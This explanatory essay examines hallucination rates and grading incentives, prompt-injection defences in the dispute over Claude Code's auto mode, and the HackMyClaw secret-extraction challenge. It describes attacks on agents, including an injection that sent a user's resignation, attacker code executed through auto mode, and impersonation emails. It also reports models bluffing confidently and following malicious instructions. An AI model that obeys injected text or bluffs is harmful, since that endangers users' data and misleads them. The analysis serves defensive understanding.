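These errors come from fitting a model to the distribution of text, not from producing one word at a time, which people also do when they talk. "It only predicts the next word" is therefore a poor explanation of hallucination, even if Klein's remark about plausibility still holds. Some errors aren't caused by missing facts. DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK" in ten separate trials, while DeepSeek-R1, a model that reasons step by step before answering, spelled the word out and found one. That case supports the view that hallucination is an engineering problem.

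### Why "I don't know" loses marks

Post-training could teach a model to admit ignorance, but Kalai and colleagues argue that developers have little incentive to teach this because most benchmarks reward guessing. As on a multiple-choice exam where a wrong answer and a blank both earn nothing, a guess can only raise the score. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine graded answers as right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth allowed partial credit, but its grading instructions suggested that an admission of ignorance might still score below a fair answer containing hallucinations.

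Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold t in the instructions and to deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. A correct answer still earns one point and "I don't know" earns zero. A model whose answer has probability p of being correct can then expect

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

points from answering. Multiplying by (1 − t) reduces this to p − t, so answering pays only if p is greater than t.

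Take t = 0.75. A wrong answer costs 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The paper prints 2 here, but its formula gives 3.) If the model is 60% likely to be right, its expected score from answering is

0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6

and it should say "I don't know". Right-or-wrong grading would give the same answer an expected +0.6. The model knows exactly as much in both cases, and only the grading has made the guess worthwhile or foolish.

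Kalai and colleagues want this rule added to the benchmarks that dominate leaderboards. Another specialised hallucination test would do little if models that guess still score highest on all the others. The researchers also want the threshold stated explicitly, so that a single model can adjust how readily it guesses to how much harm an error would do. The rule would still be needed with web search, because guessing still raises a model's score when a search finds nothing.

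The arithmetic is sound, but how much of today's hallucination it explains is a separate question. The paper offers an argument about incentives but no experiment in which a developer changed the scoring and hallucinations fell. The remedy also requires a model to estimate its own confidence fairly well, because a penalty for wrong answers won't stop a model from giving a false answer it is 95% confident in. OpenAI's published charts for GPT-4 raise some doubt about this. On multiple-choice questions, the model was well calibrated after pretraining but less so after reinforcement learning, a common part of post-training.

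### What "inevitable" means in the theorems

Several papers have proved that hallucination is inevitable in some sense, and people often cite them as if they had settled the practical question. The simplest argument is almost trivial: a model that gives every string of text a positive probability has a positive probability of producing a false one. Kalai and Vempala (2023) point this out in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, but it would be true even if the model produced a false string only once in a trillion answers, so they looked for a lower limit on the rate.

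Their limit assumes a calibrated model and arbitrary facts, such as birthdays. The 2025 paper, which generalises the limit, states that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models. Its counterexample is a program with a database of questions and answers and a calculator. The program can give the chemical symbol for gold and work out 3 + 8, and it answers "I don't know" to everything else. It never hallucinates, but the theorem doesn't apply to it because it is badly calibrated as a model of language: people don't talk like that. Developers don't have to keep a product calibrated in this sense, and post-training often makes models less calibrated.

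Another family of proofs comes from the theory of computation. These proofs treat a language model as a computer program and construct a set of correct answers that differs from that program's answers again and again, so that every possible model is wrong on infinitely many questions. But infinitely many can still be very few. There are infinitely many powers of ten, yet only ten of the whole numbers from one to a billion are powers of ten. The mathematician Atsushi Suzuki, in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, makes this objection formally and concludes that this kind of inevitability can't explain the problems people have with models in practice. (Suzuki's positive result requires enough good training data, which is a considerable thing to require.)

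The results on breadth are probably the part of this theoretical work most relevant to users. Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024) and Kalavasis and colleagues (2025) studied models that generalise beyond their training data. For broad classes of languages, such a model must either produce some invalid statements or fail to produce the full range of valid ones. Users can already have a model that never makes things up, but it will seldom answer.

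So the theorems don't settle whether the pessimists or the optimists are right about ordinary use. They are compatible with very low error rates and with models that abstain, but a proof that a low rate is possible is no evidence that any particular model has reached it.

### How often models hallucinate in late 2026

The most useful public comparison is Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, which tests models, without web search, on factual questions in fields including law, health and software engineering. In October 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, answering 68% of the questions correctly.

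Artificial Analysis bases the 4% figure only on the questions that a model failed to answer correctly, counting how often it gave a wrong answer instead of a partial one or none. A model that answered 99 out of 100 questions correctly and the last one wrongly would have a hallucination rate of 100%. The rate measures how a model responds to questions it can't answer correctly, and is a poor guide to how often a user will encounter a falsehood.

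Artificial Analysis also publishes a net score, which subtracts points for wrong answers but not for refusals. A model with as many wrong answers as correct ones scores zero. This is the scoring rule from *Why Language Models Hallucinate* with t = 0.5, where an error loses one point. Gemini 4 Carbon had the best net score, 54, and a hallucination rate of 11%, while Fable 5.1 had a net score of 46. If the net score is the percentage correct minus the percentage wrong, we can estimate each model's shares of correct answers, wrong answers and refusals, and what it would have scored under other rules.

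| Per 100 questions | Claude Fable 5.1 | Gemini 4 Carbon |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 68 | 59 |
| Wrong | 22 | 5 |
| Partial or no answer | 10 | 37 |
| Score if an error costs nothing | 68 | 59 |
| Score if an error costs 1 point | 46 | 54 |
| Score if an error costs 3 points | 2 | 45 |

(Columns may not add up to 100 because of rounding.) Fable 5.1 answers more questions correctly, so it wins under right-or-wrong grading. It also gives more than four times as many wrong answers as Carbon, and a three-point penalty for each one almost wipes out its score. Nobody told either model that errors would lose three points, and Fable 5.1 might have declined more questions if someone had. A researcher who verifies everything might reasonably prefer Fable 5.1, while someone who acts on the answers without checking them would be safer with Carbon.

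These rates are a poor guide to everyday use, because Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy for the leading models. Models are improving. Earlier in 2026, when GPT-5.5 was current, the top net score on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* was 33, on an easier set of questions. But on these harder questions, even the most accurate model doesn't meet the 20% allowance from Suleyman's forecast.

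Hallucination rates are harder to derive from the laboratories' own reports. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test on ChatGPT conversations in which users had flagged a factual error by an earlier model. GPT-6 Astra made substantially fewer errors than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and was significantly less likely to repeat the flagged mistake. This is good evidence of progress, but OpenAI warns that these conversations are especially difficult and that the error rates should not be read as rates in normal use.

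Anthropic's reports suggest that a newer model doesn't always guess less. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than Mythos 5 on factual questions it had to answer from memory. It gave more correct answers but also more incorrect ones, and its net score was slightly lower. In July 2026 Anthropic also reported "a surprising number of cases" in which Claude Opus 5 confidently stated an answer it was unsure of. These findings are consistent with Kalai and colleagues' explanation of bluffing, but they can't show on their own that grading caused it.

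Some graders have begun to penalize fabrication. In one of its benchmarks, Artificial Analysis now checks legal work against the source documents and gives no credit to work that contains a material hallucination, even if it meets every other criterion. If Kalai and colleagues are right, changes like this should reduce bluffing more than another increase in model size would. Their paper doesn't include an experiment that tests this, but the next few generations of models may provide one.

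### Failures that users notice, and failures they don't

A falling error rate doesn't reassure Klein, who told Axios that nobody feels better on hearing that most of the iceberg is under water. The remaining errors may be the convincing ones. In an invented example, a model made 100 errors in 1,000 answers two years ago, and its user caught 80 of them. Today it makes 30 and the user catches nine. The user notices almost 90% fewer errors, but the number missed has risen from 20 to 21. The danger is real even for professionals. Axios reports that an AI journalist lost a job earlier in 2026 after publishing quotations that an AI had made up.

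*A paradox of AI fluency* (Potts and Sudhof, 2026) has the best data on which failures people notice. The data come from WildChat, a collection of conversations from people who got free access to ChatGPT in exchange for letting researchers publish their transcripts. Potts and Sudhof sampled about 1,000 English conversations a month from May 2023 to July 2025, or roughly 27,000. Their main results exclude two large clusters of unusual conversations, leaving 20,969.

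They then had AI models label every conversation. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated how skilfully the user worked with the AI, on a four-level scale from minimal to high fluency, and how complex the task was. Three other models looked for signs of failure, and one of them, Claude Opus 4.6, made the final decision. A failure was visible if the conversation showed that something had gone wrong, for instance because the user objected, and invisible if the exchange seemed to end well despite an inadequate answer. In one kind of invisible failure, the "confidence trap", the AI presents false information with unwarranted certainty and the user accepts it.

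Failures appeared in 64% of the most fluent users' conversations and 24% of the least fluent users'. But 59% of the fluent users' failures were visible, compared with 12% for the least fluent. For 1,000 conversations in each group, these rates give the following counts.

| Per 1,000 conversations | Most fluent users | Least fluent users |
|---|---|---|
| With any failure | 640 | 240 |
| Visible failure only | 378 | 29 |
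| Both visible and invisible | 121 | 6 |
| Invisible failure only | 141 | 205 |

Fluent users had about 2.7 times as many conversations with a failure as the least fluent users, but about 14 times as many with a visible failure (499 against 35). The least fluent users had more conversations in which every failure stayed hidden.

Part of the reason is that fluent users ask for harder things. Their tasks averaged 3.1 on a five-point complexity scale, compared with 1.5 for the least fluent users. They also worked through the problem with the AI in 93% of their conversations, refining the request and questioning the replies, while the least fluent users did so in under 1% of theirs. When Potts and Sudhof accounted for task complexity and conversation length, more fluent users still had more success and more visible failures.

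Some of that link is built into the labels, because the AI judged a user to be fluent partly for pushing back, and pushing back also makes a failure visible. The link may also run in the other direction, since a person whose first answer is fine has no chance to show skill at correcting it. The labels describe single conversations, so the same person could count as fluent in one and not in another. And some of the least fluent users may have noticed a bad answer and left, which would look like an invisible failure in the transcript.

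The study also covers every kind of failure, including answers to the wrong question and conversations that repeat without making progress, so 64% is not a hallucination rate. Its newest model was GPT-4.1-mini, which is far behind the models of late 2026, so the percentages are out of date. But there is no obvious reason why better models would have removed the difference between users who check and users who don't.

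That difference is enough to make two reasonable heavy users disagree. Suppose a lawyer and an events organiser use the same model every day. The lawyer gives it long contracts and compares each clause with the original. The organiser asks for invitations and meeting summaries, and sends them if they read well. If their experience resembled that of the two groups in the table, the lawyer would see something go wrong in about half of all conversations and the organiser in about one in thirty. The lawyer would conclude that hallucination is far from fixed, and the organiser that it is mostly fixed. Both would be accurately reporting what they saw, and they could disagree without either of them liking the tool, feeling in control of it or having grown used to it.

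Fluent users see more failures, but they won't necessarily be the pessimists, because they are also more likely to recover at least partly from those failures. The lawyer may come to see a wrong clause as a nuisance that takes a minute to correct, while the organiser could become pessimistic after a single summary that invents a promise to a client. Daily use alone doesn't make anyone's estimate accurate, because people can't learn from errors they never discover.

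If the organiser and the lawyer disagree only because they have seen different evidence, they should agree about the error rate for each kind of work once they have seen the same data. Someone independent could test this fairly easily by checking the organiser's last 200 summaries against recordings of the meetings and the lawyer's last 200 clauses against the contracts, then showing both people all the results.

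## Prompt injection: the 2026 dispute over Claude Code's automatic approvals

Specialists who call prompt injection unfixable usually base the claim on the lack of a boundary between instructions and data in the text a model reads, rather than on how often attacks succeed. If they are right, nobody can guarantee safety, but attacks might still work half the time or once in a million attempts. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic staff and their critics made claims about both whether Claude Code could be guaranteed safe and how often attacks on it succeeded, and an answer to one could easily be mistaken for an answer to the other.

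### Why specialists call the problem structural

In December 2025, David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre argued that the usual defences against prompt injection try to impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that, unlike a database, has none. Developers train models to prioritise instructions over anything in the data that looks like one, mark which passages are data, or scan incoming text for attacks. These methods can make a successful attack less likely. Blocking known phrases works poorly because an attacker can reword a request in endless ways.

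David C concludes that prompt injection "may never be totally mitigated" the way SQL injection can be, and that if a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, a language model may be the wrong tool for it. SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010, when many websites depended on SQL databases and few had protected themselves. Better defaults came only after a decade of breaches. David C fears a similar wave of attacks on AI systems.

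Some experiments also suggest that marking the source of text gives less protection than one would hope. Developers wrap each part of a conversation in markers that show whether it comes from the developer, the user or the model itself. Willison, in *163 posts tagged "prompt-injection"*, describes research by Charles Ye, Jasmine Cui and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, who found that models can give more weight to the style of a passage than to its markers. An outsider's text can then pass for the model's own reasoning if it imitates the style of that reasoning.

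OpenAI reached a similar conclusion two weeks after David C, when it wrote about Atlas, its web browser with a built-in agent. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes prompt injection as "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" and compares it to scams. The comparison fairly summarizes the company's position, because nobody expects to eliminate fraud, but most people still use email every day without losing their savings.

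OpenAI tries to find attacks before criminals do. It used reinforcement learning, which rewards whatever works, to train a model to attack its own agent. The model drafts an attack, tests it in a simulator that shows how the agent would respond, including its private reasoning, and revises the draft several times before choosing a final version. It found strategies that OpenAI's human testers had missed. In one demonstration, an attack led an agent to send the user's resignation to the CEO instead of writing an out-of-office reply. OpenAI trains the agent to resist the attacks the model finds, then repeats the process, which it doesn't expect to end.

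Ariel Fogel, who gave the same diagnosis at a trade conference in June 2026, also doubted the popular rules of thumb, according to Infosecurity Magazine. Under Meta's "rule of two", an agent working without human approval may have at most two of the three parts of Willison's lethal trifecta (private data, untrusted content and a way to send information out). Fogel thought the rule was helpful but pointed to research in which attacks worked with only two.

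These specialists' opinions are not independent. David C thanks the security researcher Johann Rehberger for discussions and borrows a design rule from Willison. Fogel builds on Willison's trifecta and works for Pillar Security, which sells protection for AI systems. Before any of these statements, an April 2025 security blog post, *There Is Nothing Responsible About Disclosure Of Every Successful Prompt Injection*, held that nobody can fix prompt injection and that defenders should treat it like malware, as an inherent risk of general-purpose computers. So the number of experts who agree is only weak evidence. OpenAI's agreement should count for more, since the company sells agents and would benefit from the opposite conclusion.

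The structural argument is a strong reason to doubt that anyone can guarantee protection against prompt injection, but it is almost no help in estimating how often attacks will succeed. A new office clerk also has no enforced boundary between the manager's instructions and a convincing letter from a stranger. Offices manage this risk partly because clerks learn to recognise such letters and partly because clerks can't sign large cheques.

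### Falling attack success rates

The optimists' best evidence comes from tests, many of which developers publish in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. Early in 2026, according to VentureBeat, an Anthropic system card showed persistent attackers getting past the defences more than half the time. By late May the company had figures for attacks on a browser agent. VentureBeat reports that without safeguards, individual attempts succeeded 50.7% of the time against Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 31.5% against the newer Opus 4.8. Safeguards cut the Opus 4.8 rate to 0.5%.

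In July Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, called Opus 5 "our least prompt injectable model yet". Its successor, Claude Opus 5.5, came out in September. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the new model reports similar or better results than Opus 5 on every injection test, but Anthropic also found it more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions.

OpenAI distinguishes direct attacks, in which the user tries to override the developer's instructions, from indirect attacks, which arrive through a tool, for example in a web page or an email. Most prompt injection against agents is indirect. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports OpenAI's August figures for both. The table lists them alongside Anthropic's browser results and results from Trajectory Labs, which Anthropic commissioned to test Claude Code and OpenAI's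 rival coding agent, Codex.

| Test | Model and setting | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, browser agent | Sonnet 4.6, no safeguards | 50.7% |
| Anthropic, browser agent | Opus 4.8, no safeguards | 31.5% |
| Anthropic, browser agent | Opus 4.8, with safeguards | 0.5% |
| OpenAI, direct attacks | GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.05% |
| OpenAI, indirect attacks | GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.77% |
| Trajectory Labs | GPT-5.6 Sol, full access | 19.03% |
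| Trajectory Labs | GPT-5.6 Sol, automatic review | 5.83% |
| Trajectory Labs | Three Claude models, no permission checks | 0.09% |
| Trajectory Labs | Three Claude models, auto mode | 0% |

GPT-5.6 Sol appears four times, and its highest attack success rate is almost 400 times its lowest. The rate depends on who wrote the attacks, how long they spent on them and what could have stopped the model from taking the harmful action. None of these figures measures the chance that a given company will suffer a breach, a point TechRepublic makes about OpenAI's figures. Comparisons within one test are more reliable, and they show that newer models and added safeguards greatly lower the rate.

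Progress has also been uneven. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research institute Simula, reports that Mythos 5 and its safeguards had become less effective at blocking injections, and that OpenAI's documents for GPT-5.5 showed similar regressions.

Large numbers of attacks can mislead as well. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection thousands of times*, describes an experiment by researchers in Canada, China and Sweden who set two automated attack tools on the same small model. One tool collected 7,132 successful attacks and the other 4,282. The researchers trained a copy of the model on each collection, then attacked both copies in ways that neither had met. At its worst, the copy trained on the bigger collection fell in 19 of 40 tasks, and the other copy in 11. The researchers think that once a tool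 finds a trick that works, it keeps rewording it, so the bigger collection contained more copies and not more ideas. (The 40 tasks were known weak spots, and the same pattern appeared in three of the four setups tried.)

The researchers then built a training method that rewards the attack tool for finding new techniques and teaches the agent to check whether each action serves the user's request. Ready-made attacks succeeded against the resulting agents in less than 0.5% of attempts. Attackers who rewrote their text over about 250 tries succeeded on up to 10% of the 40 hard tasks. Optimists and pessimists could each cite one of these figures, even though both describe agents with the same training.

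### Separating instructions from data by design

A different approach builds the missing boundary around the model, which remains as easy to fool as before. David C cites a 2025 paper by Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich as one of the first major publications on this. Their design uses two models. One sees only the user's request and writes a plan as a short program. The other reads the untrusted material but can't use any tools, so it can only fill in blanks in the plan. Ordinary software runs the program and, before each action, checks where every piece of information came from.

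Suppose a user asks an agent to pay the plumber's latest invoice. The first model writes a plan to find the invoice, read the amount and account number, and make the payment. The second model opens the invoice. Any instructions hidden in it, such as to forward the user's inbox, have no effect because the model that chooses the steps never receives them. A forger could still put in a false account number, so the software also needs a rule, such as allowing payments only to accounts the user has already saved.

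This does offer something like a guarantee, but the plan has to be made before the agent reads anything untrusted. That works better for processing an invoice than for fixing a software bug, where the agent reads an error message, then some documentation, then a stranger's code, and chooses each step based on what it learned from the last. People use Claude Code for that kind of work, and a design that forbade it would remove much of the reason for using the product.

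Partial versions are easier to add. Claude's chat product has a tool for opening web pages, and Willison praises the rule that it may open only addresses that the user entered or that Claude's search tool returned. Ordinary software enforces the rule, so an attacker can't change it by persuading the model. In July 2026 Ayush Paul found an exception in the rule that an attacker could exploit, and Anthropic removed it. Deleting the faulty part of a rule like this can fix the flaw permanently, whereas a model that has learned to resist one wording of an attack may still fall for another.

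### Auto mode and the claim of July 2026

Anthropic released auto mode in March 2026 as a compromise. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) describes a sandbox as safe but hard to maintain, because users have to configure each new capability. Permission prompts need no configuration, but users were approving 93% of them, and Anthropic worried that they had stopped reading them. Many users turned the prompts off.

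In auto mode, other models decide whether to approve Claude Code's actions, so the user doesn't have to. In the conversation that Willison published in July, Thariq Shihipar of the Claude Code team explained that a classifier, a version of Anthropic's Sonnet model, checks each action against the conversation and the user's instructions. If the user has said not to publish the code, for example, the classifier should block any attempt to do so. Separate probes scan incoming material for signs of injection and, if they find any, add a warning before Claude sees the material. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval.

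Auto mode also works with the sandbox. When the agent tries to do something the sandbox forbids, such as contact a new website, the classifier can decide whether to allow it. This saves the user trouble but weakens the sandbox's guarantee, because some exceptions now depend on a model's judgment.

In that conversation, Cat Wu said the team had "pretty much mitigated every attack" right after a description of outside testers trying to trick Claude Code. Wu said the team had mitigated every issue those testers found, so "every attack" may have meant only the attacks people had shown them. Willison replied, "That is a big claim." Wu then conceded that auto mode would miss some things and promised to publish the evidence. A few minutes later, Shihipar said that auto mode "has to be basically flawless" for Claude to work on its own over long periods.

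### Zero successes in 720 attempts

Anthropic published the evidence on 7 August, a week before it began making auto mode the default. For the injection test, Trajectory Labs wrote 72 scenarios that Anthropic had not seen and ran each ten times. A successful attack would have done irreversible harm outside the test, such as leaking sensitive data or committing fraud. None of the 720 attempts worked against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode.

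The other results in the same test make this one less informative about auto mode than it looks. Anthropic reports percentages, which we can convert to counts. GPT-5.6 Sol's 5.83% is 42 successes out of 720 attempts, and its 19.03% is 137. The Claude models without permission checks averaged 0.09%, which fits two successes in 2,160 attempts, or 720 for each of three models. Auto mode therefore had about two successful attacks to prevent, so the test provides very little evidence about what the classifier adds. It is good evidence that the underlying models resisted these attacks.

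Trajectory Labs had also optimised the attacks against Claude Opus 4.7, an older model that was not among those in the results. The comparison between Claude and GPT-5.6 Sol is fair because the attacks had not been tried on either before, but a determined attacker would optimise against the current model. However, the testers used their own browser connection, which left out both companies' built-in browser safeguards and probably made the products look worse than they are.

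How low a success rate does the clean result support? The rule of three, a statistical rule of thumb, says that after *n* independent trials with no successes, we can be 95% confident that the true rate is below 3/*n*. For 720 trials this gives

3/720 ≈ 0.4%

but the trials were not 720 different attacks. If a scenario's text fails to persuade a model once, it will probably fail the next nine times as well. If the repeats tell us nothing new, we have only 72 trials, and the limit is

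3/72 ≈ 4%

which is ten times higher. The truth probably lies in between. Statisticians describe how alike the repeats are with a number *r* that runs from 0 (the runs of a scenario are unrelated) to 1 (they always agree), and the effective number of trials is then 720/(1 + 9*r*). With *r* at 0.5, that comes to about 131 trials and a limit of 2.3%.

We can't estimate *r* when all ten attempts fail in every scenario. The results for GPT-5.6 Sol could help, because they include 42 successes. Those might have come from as few as five scenarios that worked nearly every time, in which case the repeats added almost nothing, or from 42 scenarios that worked once each, in which case the repeats added a lot. The averages Anthropic published don't distinguish between these cases, but a table of results by scenario would.

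Even 72 could be too generous. The experiment that Zorz describes suggests that attack collections tend to reuse a few tricks. If the 72 scenarios relied on only 15 different tricks, the rule of three would put the limit at about 20%. (The number 15 is invented, but some such number exists.)

None of these limits covers kinds of attack that are missing from the test set. The rule assumes that future attacks and tested ones are drawn at random from the same pool, but an attacker who knows which attacks fail will look for a different one.

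Anthropic's announcement also includes a less favorable test of the classifier. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into real coding sessions, and the classifier missed 12% of them. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, it missed 7%. On attacks that Anthropic never saw, the new version caught about half of those the old version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old version had caught. Anthropic warns that the attacks were deliberately difficult, so 7% is not the miss rate to expect in real use.

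A 7% miss rate and a clean record can both be accurate, because an attack has to get past both the model and the classifier. Suppose 0.09% of attacks fool the model, and the classifier misses 7% of the harmful actions that follow. If the two failures are independent, an attack succeeds about 0.006% of the time, or once in 16,000 attempts. Shihipar described this kind of layering as a "Swiss cheese defense", in which each slice has holes but the holes rarely line up.

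That is a good argument for random attacks, but a determined attacker looks for actions that will get past both layers. An action that looks innocent enough for the model to take will often look innocent to the classifier too, so the classifier is much more likely to fail once the model has. If the classifier missed half of the attacks that fooled the model, the combined rate would be about seven times as high. The disagreement between Anthropic and its critics depends heavily on how independent these layers are under deliberate attack, which the published tests don't measure.

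### Rehberger's result and Anthropic's reply

Willison responded to the announcement on 8 August, readily accepting that auto mode was better than asking people to approve everything. Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 paid testers had reached the same conclusion. Willison was less convinced about prompt injection. He had publicly predicted a "challenger disaster" for the security of coding agents in 2026, a reference to the space shuttle lost in 1986, and now hoped to be proved wrong. But he wanted more independent confirmation, and named one type of attack that no version of auto mode seemed able to stop.

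Later that month Johann Rehberger reported an attack that made Claude Code, running Opus 5 in auto mode, execute an attacker's code in 60% to 80% of runs, across three variants with five runs each. The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code* quotes Rehberger calling the numbers "representative for a motivated attack, but not comprehensive". Five runs per variant is a very small sample, so four successes in five are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 28% to more than 99%.

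The imprecision matters less than it would in a study of ordinary use. Fifteen runs by one expert provide almost no evidence about how often Claude Code users suffer attacks, but one success is enough to show that a determined attacker can succeed, and Trajectory Labs' 720 failures don't change that.

Anthropic told Rehberger that the product was working as designed. In Rehberger's paraphrase, the company called auto mode a convenience feature that relies on a "best-effort classifier" and does not guarantee security. Crosley writes in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* that Anthropic closed the report as "Informative". Crosley defends Anthropic's answer as the correct way to think about auto mode.

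Both accounts include the argument that a classifier can't be expected to catch a chain of steps that each look harmless, and that real protection comes from isolating the agent from the rest of the computer and controlling its network traffic. The Next Web attributes this argument to Rehberger, while Crosley presents it as Anthropic's position. If Crosley is right, Anthropic and Rehberger agree about what would have protected the user.

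Either way, the reply fits the caveats in Anthropic's written announcement. It is much harder to reconcile with "basically flawless", or with Shihipar's suggestion that the announcement's title should have been "defeating the lethal trifecta". A company has reasons to sound more confident when it launches a feature than when someone reports a flaw in it. Users who heard only the launch claims could reasonably have expected more than a best effort.

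Willison (2026), in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*, at first treated Rehberger's result as a test of Anthropic's claims about prompt injection. He added a correction on 30 August, after a commenter, hyperpape, pointed out that the model never obeyed malicious instructions from the attacker's website. Willison agreed and called the attack a "confused environment attack", in which the agent's surroundings lead it to do harm.

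The correction narrows what the result shows. Trajectory Labs' finding about prompt injection stands, because Rehberger used a different technique. The result also supports the structural argument less than it first seemed to, since the attack might still have worked on a model that perfectly separated instructions from data. But it does count against Wu's phrase "every attack", at least on a broad reading. It also matters to users who took auto mode for protection against attackers in general, because a criminal's program running on their computer harms them whatever the technique is called.

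The case for containment is fairly strong, because a sandbox with no passwords and tight control over network traffic limits the damage from either kind of attack without anyone having to classify the attack first. Anthropic nonetheless announced on 22 October that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps the following week.

### What is left for psychology to explain

Most of the dispute arises because the participants are addressing different questions. Willison accepted Wu's comparison of auto mode with an average human reviewer, and Anthropic's reply to Rehberger accepted that a determined attacker might get through.

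The remaining disagreement about the product is over defaults. Anthropic thinks a classifier people will leave on protects them better than a sandbox they won't set up. Rehberger and Willison want unattended agents to run in a sandbox wherever an attacker might target them. The right default depends on how many users attackers target, what those users' computers hold and how much trouble a sandbox causes. A student with a practice project and an engineer with access to a bank's servers could agree on every probability and still choose differently, because a successful attack on the engineer would do more damage.

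Part of the disagreement also comes from differences in evidence, because when Wu spoke in July, the Claude Code team had seen thousands of tests that Willison had not. Willison is pessimistic but seems to take the data into account, having changed both opinions and habits as evidence arrived. In June, Willison wrote that the laboratories' training appeared to be making injections much harder to carry out, though not hard enough to trust an agent with anything irreversible. By the time Willison spoke with Wu, Willison had been using auto mode by default for about three weeks, after a long period with no checks.

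Willison has ordinary reasons to ask for independent confirmation, and his request need not imply a bias against Anthropic. Anthropic paid for the test and chose when to publish it, and the test barely exercised the feature it was meant to support. Rehberger's evidence also deserves less weight, because security researchers naturally publish the attacks that work.

A psychological difference is most likely where people read the same document and came away with different impressions. Shihipar saw the 720 failed attempts and thought of the word "defeating", while Willison thought of what the test had left out. The researchers in Simula's analysis found that Anthropic's system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 reported regressions "quietly beneath a reassuring headline". In each case the company's employees were more reassured than the outsiders, just as industry toxicologists were less worried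 about chemicals than toxicologists elsewhere.

This is suggestive, but the cases are few and the explanations overlap. Shihipar works for Anthropic, uses the product constantly, evidently likes it and has seen internal tests, so we can't tell which of these made Shihipar confident. OpenAI's staff have similar incentives but published a much more cautious statement. Willison also uses Claude Code heavily and with obvious pleasure but isn't among the optimists, which suggests that liking a tool doesn't reliably lower people's estimate of its dangers.

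That leaves little for psychology to explain here, mainly how far people trust a test that the seller commissioned and how strong a word they use for a good result. To measure even that, someone would have to ask both sides one precise question, such as how likely a skilled attacker with a week to spare would be to steal a planted password from Claude Code in auto mode with no sandbox. Neither Wu's remarks in July nor Willison's posts in August include such an estimate, so we can't tell whether they disagree about the risk by a factor of two or a thousand.

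## An assistant that survived 6,000 attacks: what a clean record shows

In February 2026 the developer Fernando Irarrázaval gave an AI agent an email address and a secret, then invited readers of Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, to extract the secret by email. About 2,000 people sent roughly 6,000 emails, and none succeeded. Anyone who thinks prompt injection is fixable in practice can cite this result, which didn't come from an AI laboratory. How strongly it supports their view depends on what a clean record can show, and the same is true of a developer's experience of using a coding agent for a year without trouble.

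### The challenge

The agent, Fiu, ran on OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, with Claude Opus 4.6 as its model. Irarrázaval explains in *What happens when you put an AI agent's email on Hacker News* (2026) that its only protection was about fifteen lines of instructions. These forbade it to reveal the file that held the secret, or to run commands, change its own files or send data elsewhere when asked to by email. Fiu could send email, and only another instruction required it to get its owner's approval first, so nothing else would have stopped the leak if an attacker had talked the model out of its instructions.

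The contest's website, HackMyClaw's *Get Your Claws On The Secrets* (2026), allowed attacks only by email. People could try more than once but couldn't send automated mass mailings. The prize rose from $100 to $1,000 after sponsors joined. Fiu didn't normally reply to failed attempts, because answering everyone would have cost too much.

After three days, the assistant had received 4,000 emails from 1,600 senders. People sent fake support tickets, posed as administrators and switched languages, and one person sent 20 variations in four minutes. Crude attacks failed at once, and subtler ones also failed, though Irarrázaval thought they "got closer". Google suspended the account, and the owner's bill for the model eventually reached $500.

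Irarrázaval concluded that prompt injection is a real problem but "not unsolvable", and claimed only that clear instructions and a capable model had stopped basic attacks. A smaller model would probably have done worse, and the same model might have done worse against a patient attacker who could exchange 20 emails with it.

### What 6,000 failures rule out

Suppose that every hostile email has the same chance *p* of success and that the emails are independent. The chance that *n* of them all fail is then (1 − p)^n. To find the highest *p* that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, we set that chance to 5%:

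(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

and when *p* is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p. So *p* is about 3/*n*, which is the rule of three that also set the limits for the 720 failed attempts against Claude Code. For 6,000 emails it gives

3/6,000 = 0.0005

or 0.05%. A mailbox that receives 100 hostile emails a day receives 36,500 a year, and at that rate about 18 of them would succeed.

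Eighteen leaks a year is an upper limit, and the true number could be zero. To have the same confidence that there would be no more than one leak a year, an owner would need to see about 110,000 attacks fail in a row. That calculation assumes that the emails were independent of each other and resembled future attacks, and neither is true here.

### Why the emails were not 6,000 separate trials

Fiu read its mail in batches, hourly at first and later every three hours. In hentrep's (2026) Hacker News discussion, *HackMyClaw*, jimrandomh predicted that the defender would win because of this batching, since a subtle request for the secret is much easier to recognise among twenty clumsy ones. Irarrázaval agreed that batching affected the exercise, and said that testing each email with a fresh assistant would cost more.

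The agent also kept notes between batches. Around the 500th email, it noted that the volume of mail suggested a coordinated security exercise. After a few hundred attacks, it began skipping emails as probable injections, and Irarrázaval had to restart it several times. Many later attackers were therefore testing an agent that already expected an attack, and some were testing one that barely read their emails.

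We can't calculate the effective number of trials, but the ceiling depends heavily on it. If we count each sender as one trial, there were 2,000, and the ceiling rises to 0.15%. If we count each batch, there were at most 72 in the first three days of hourly checks, and the ceiling for those days is about 4%. The second figure is surely too high, since a batch contained many different ideas, any of which could have worked.

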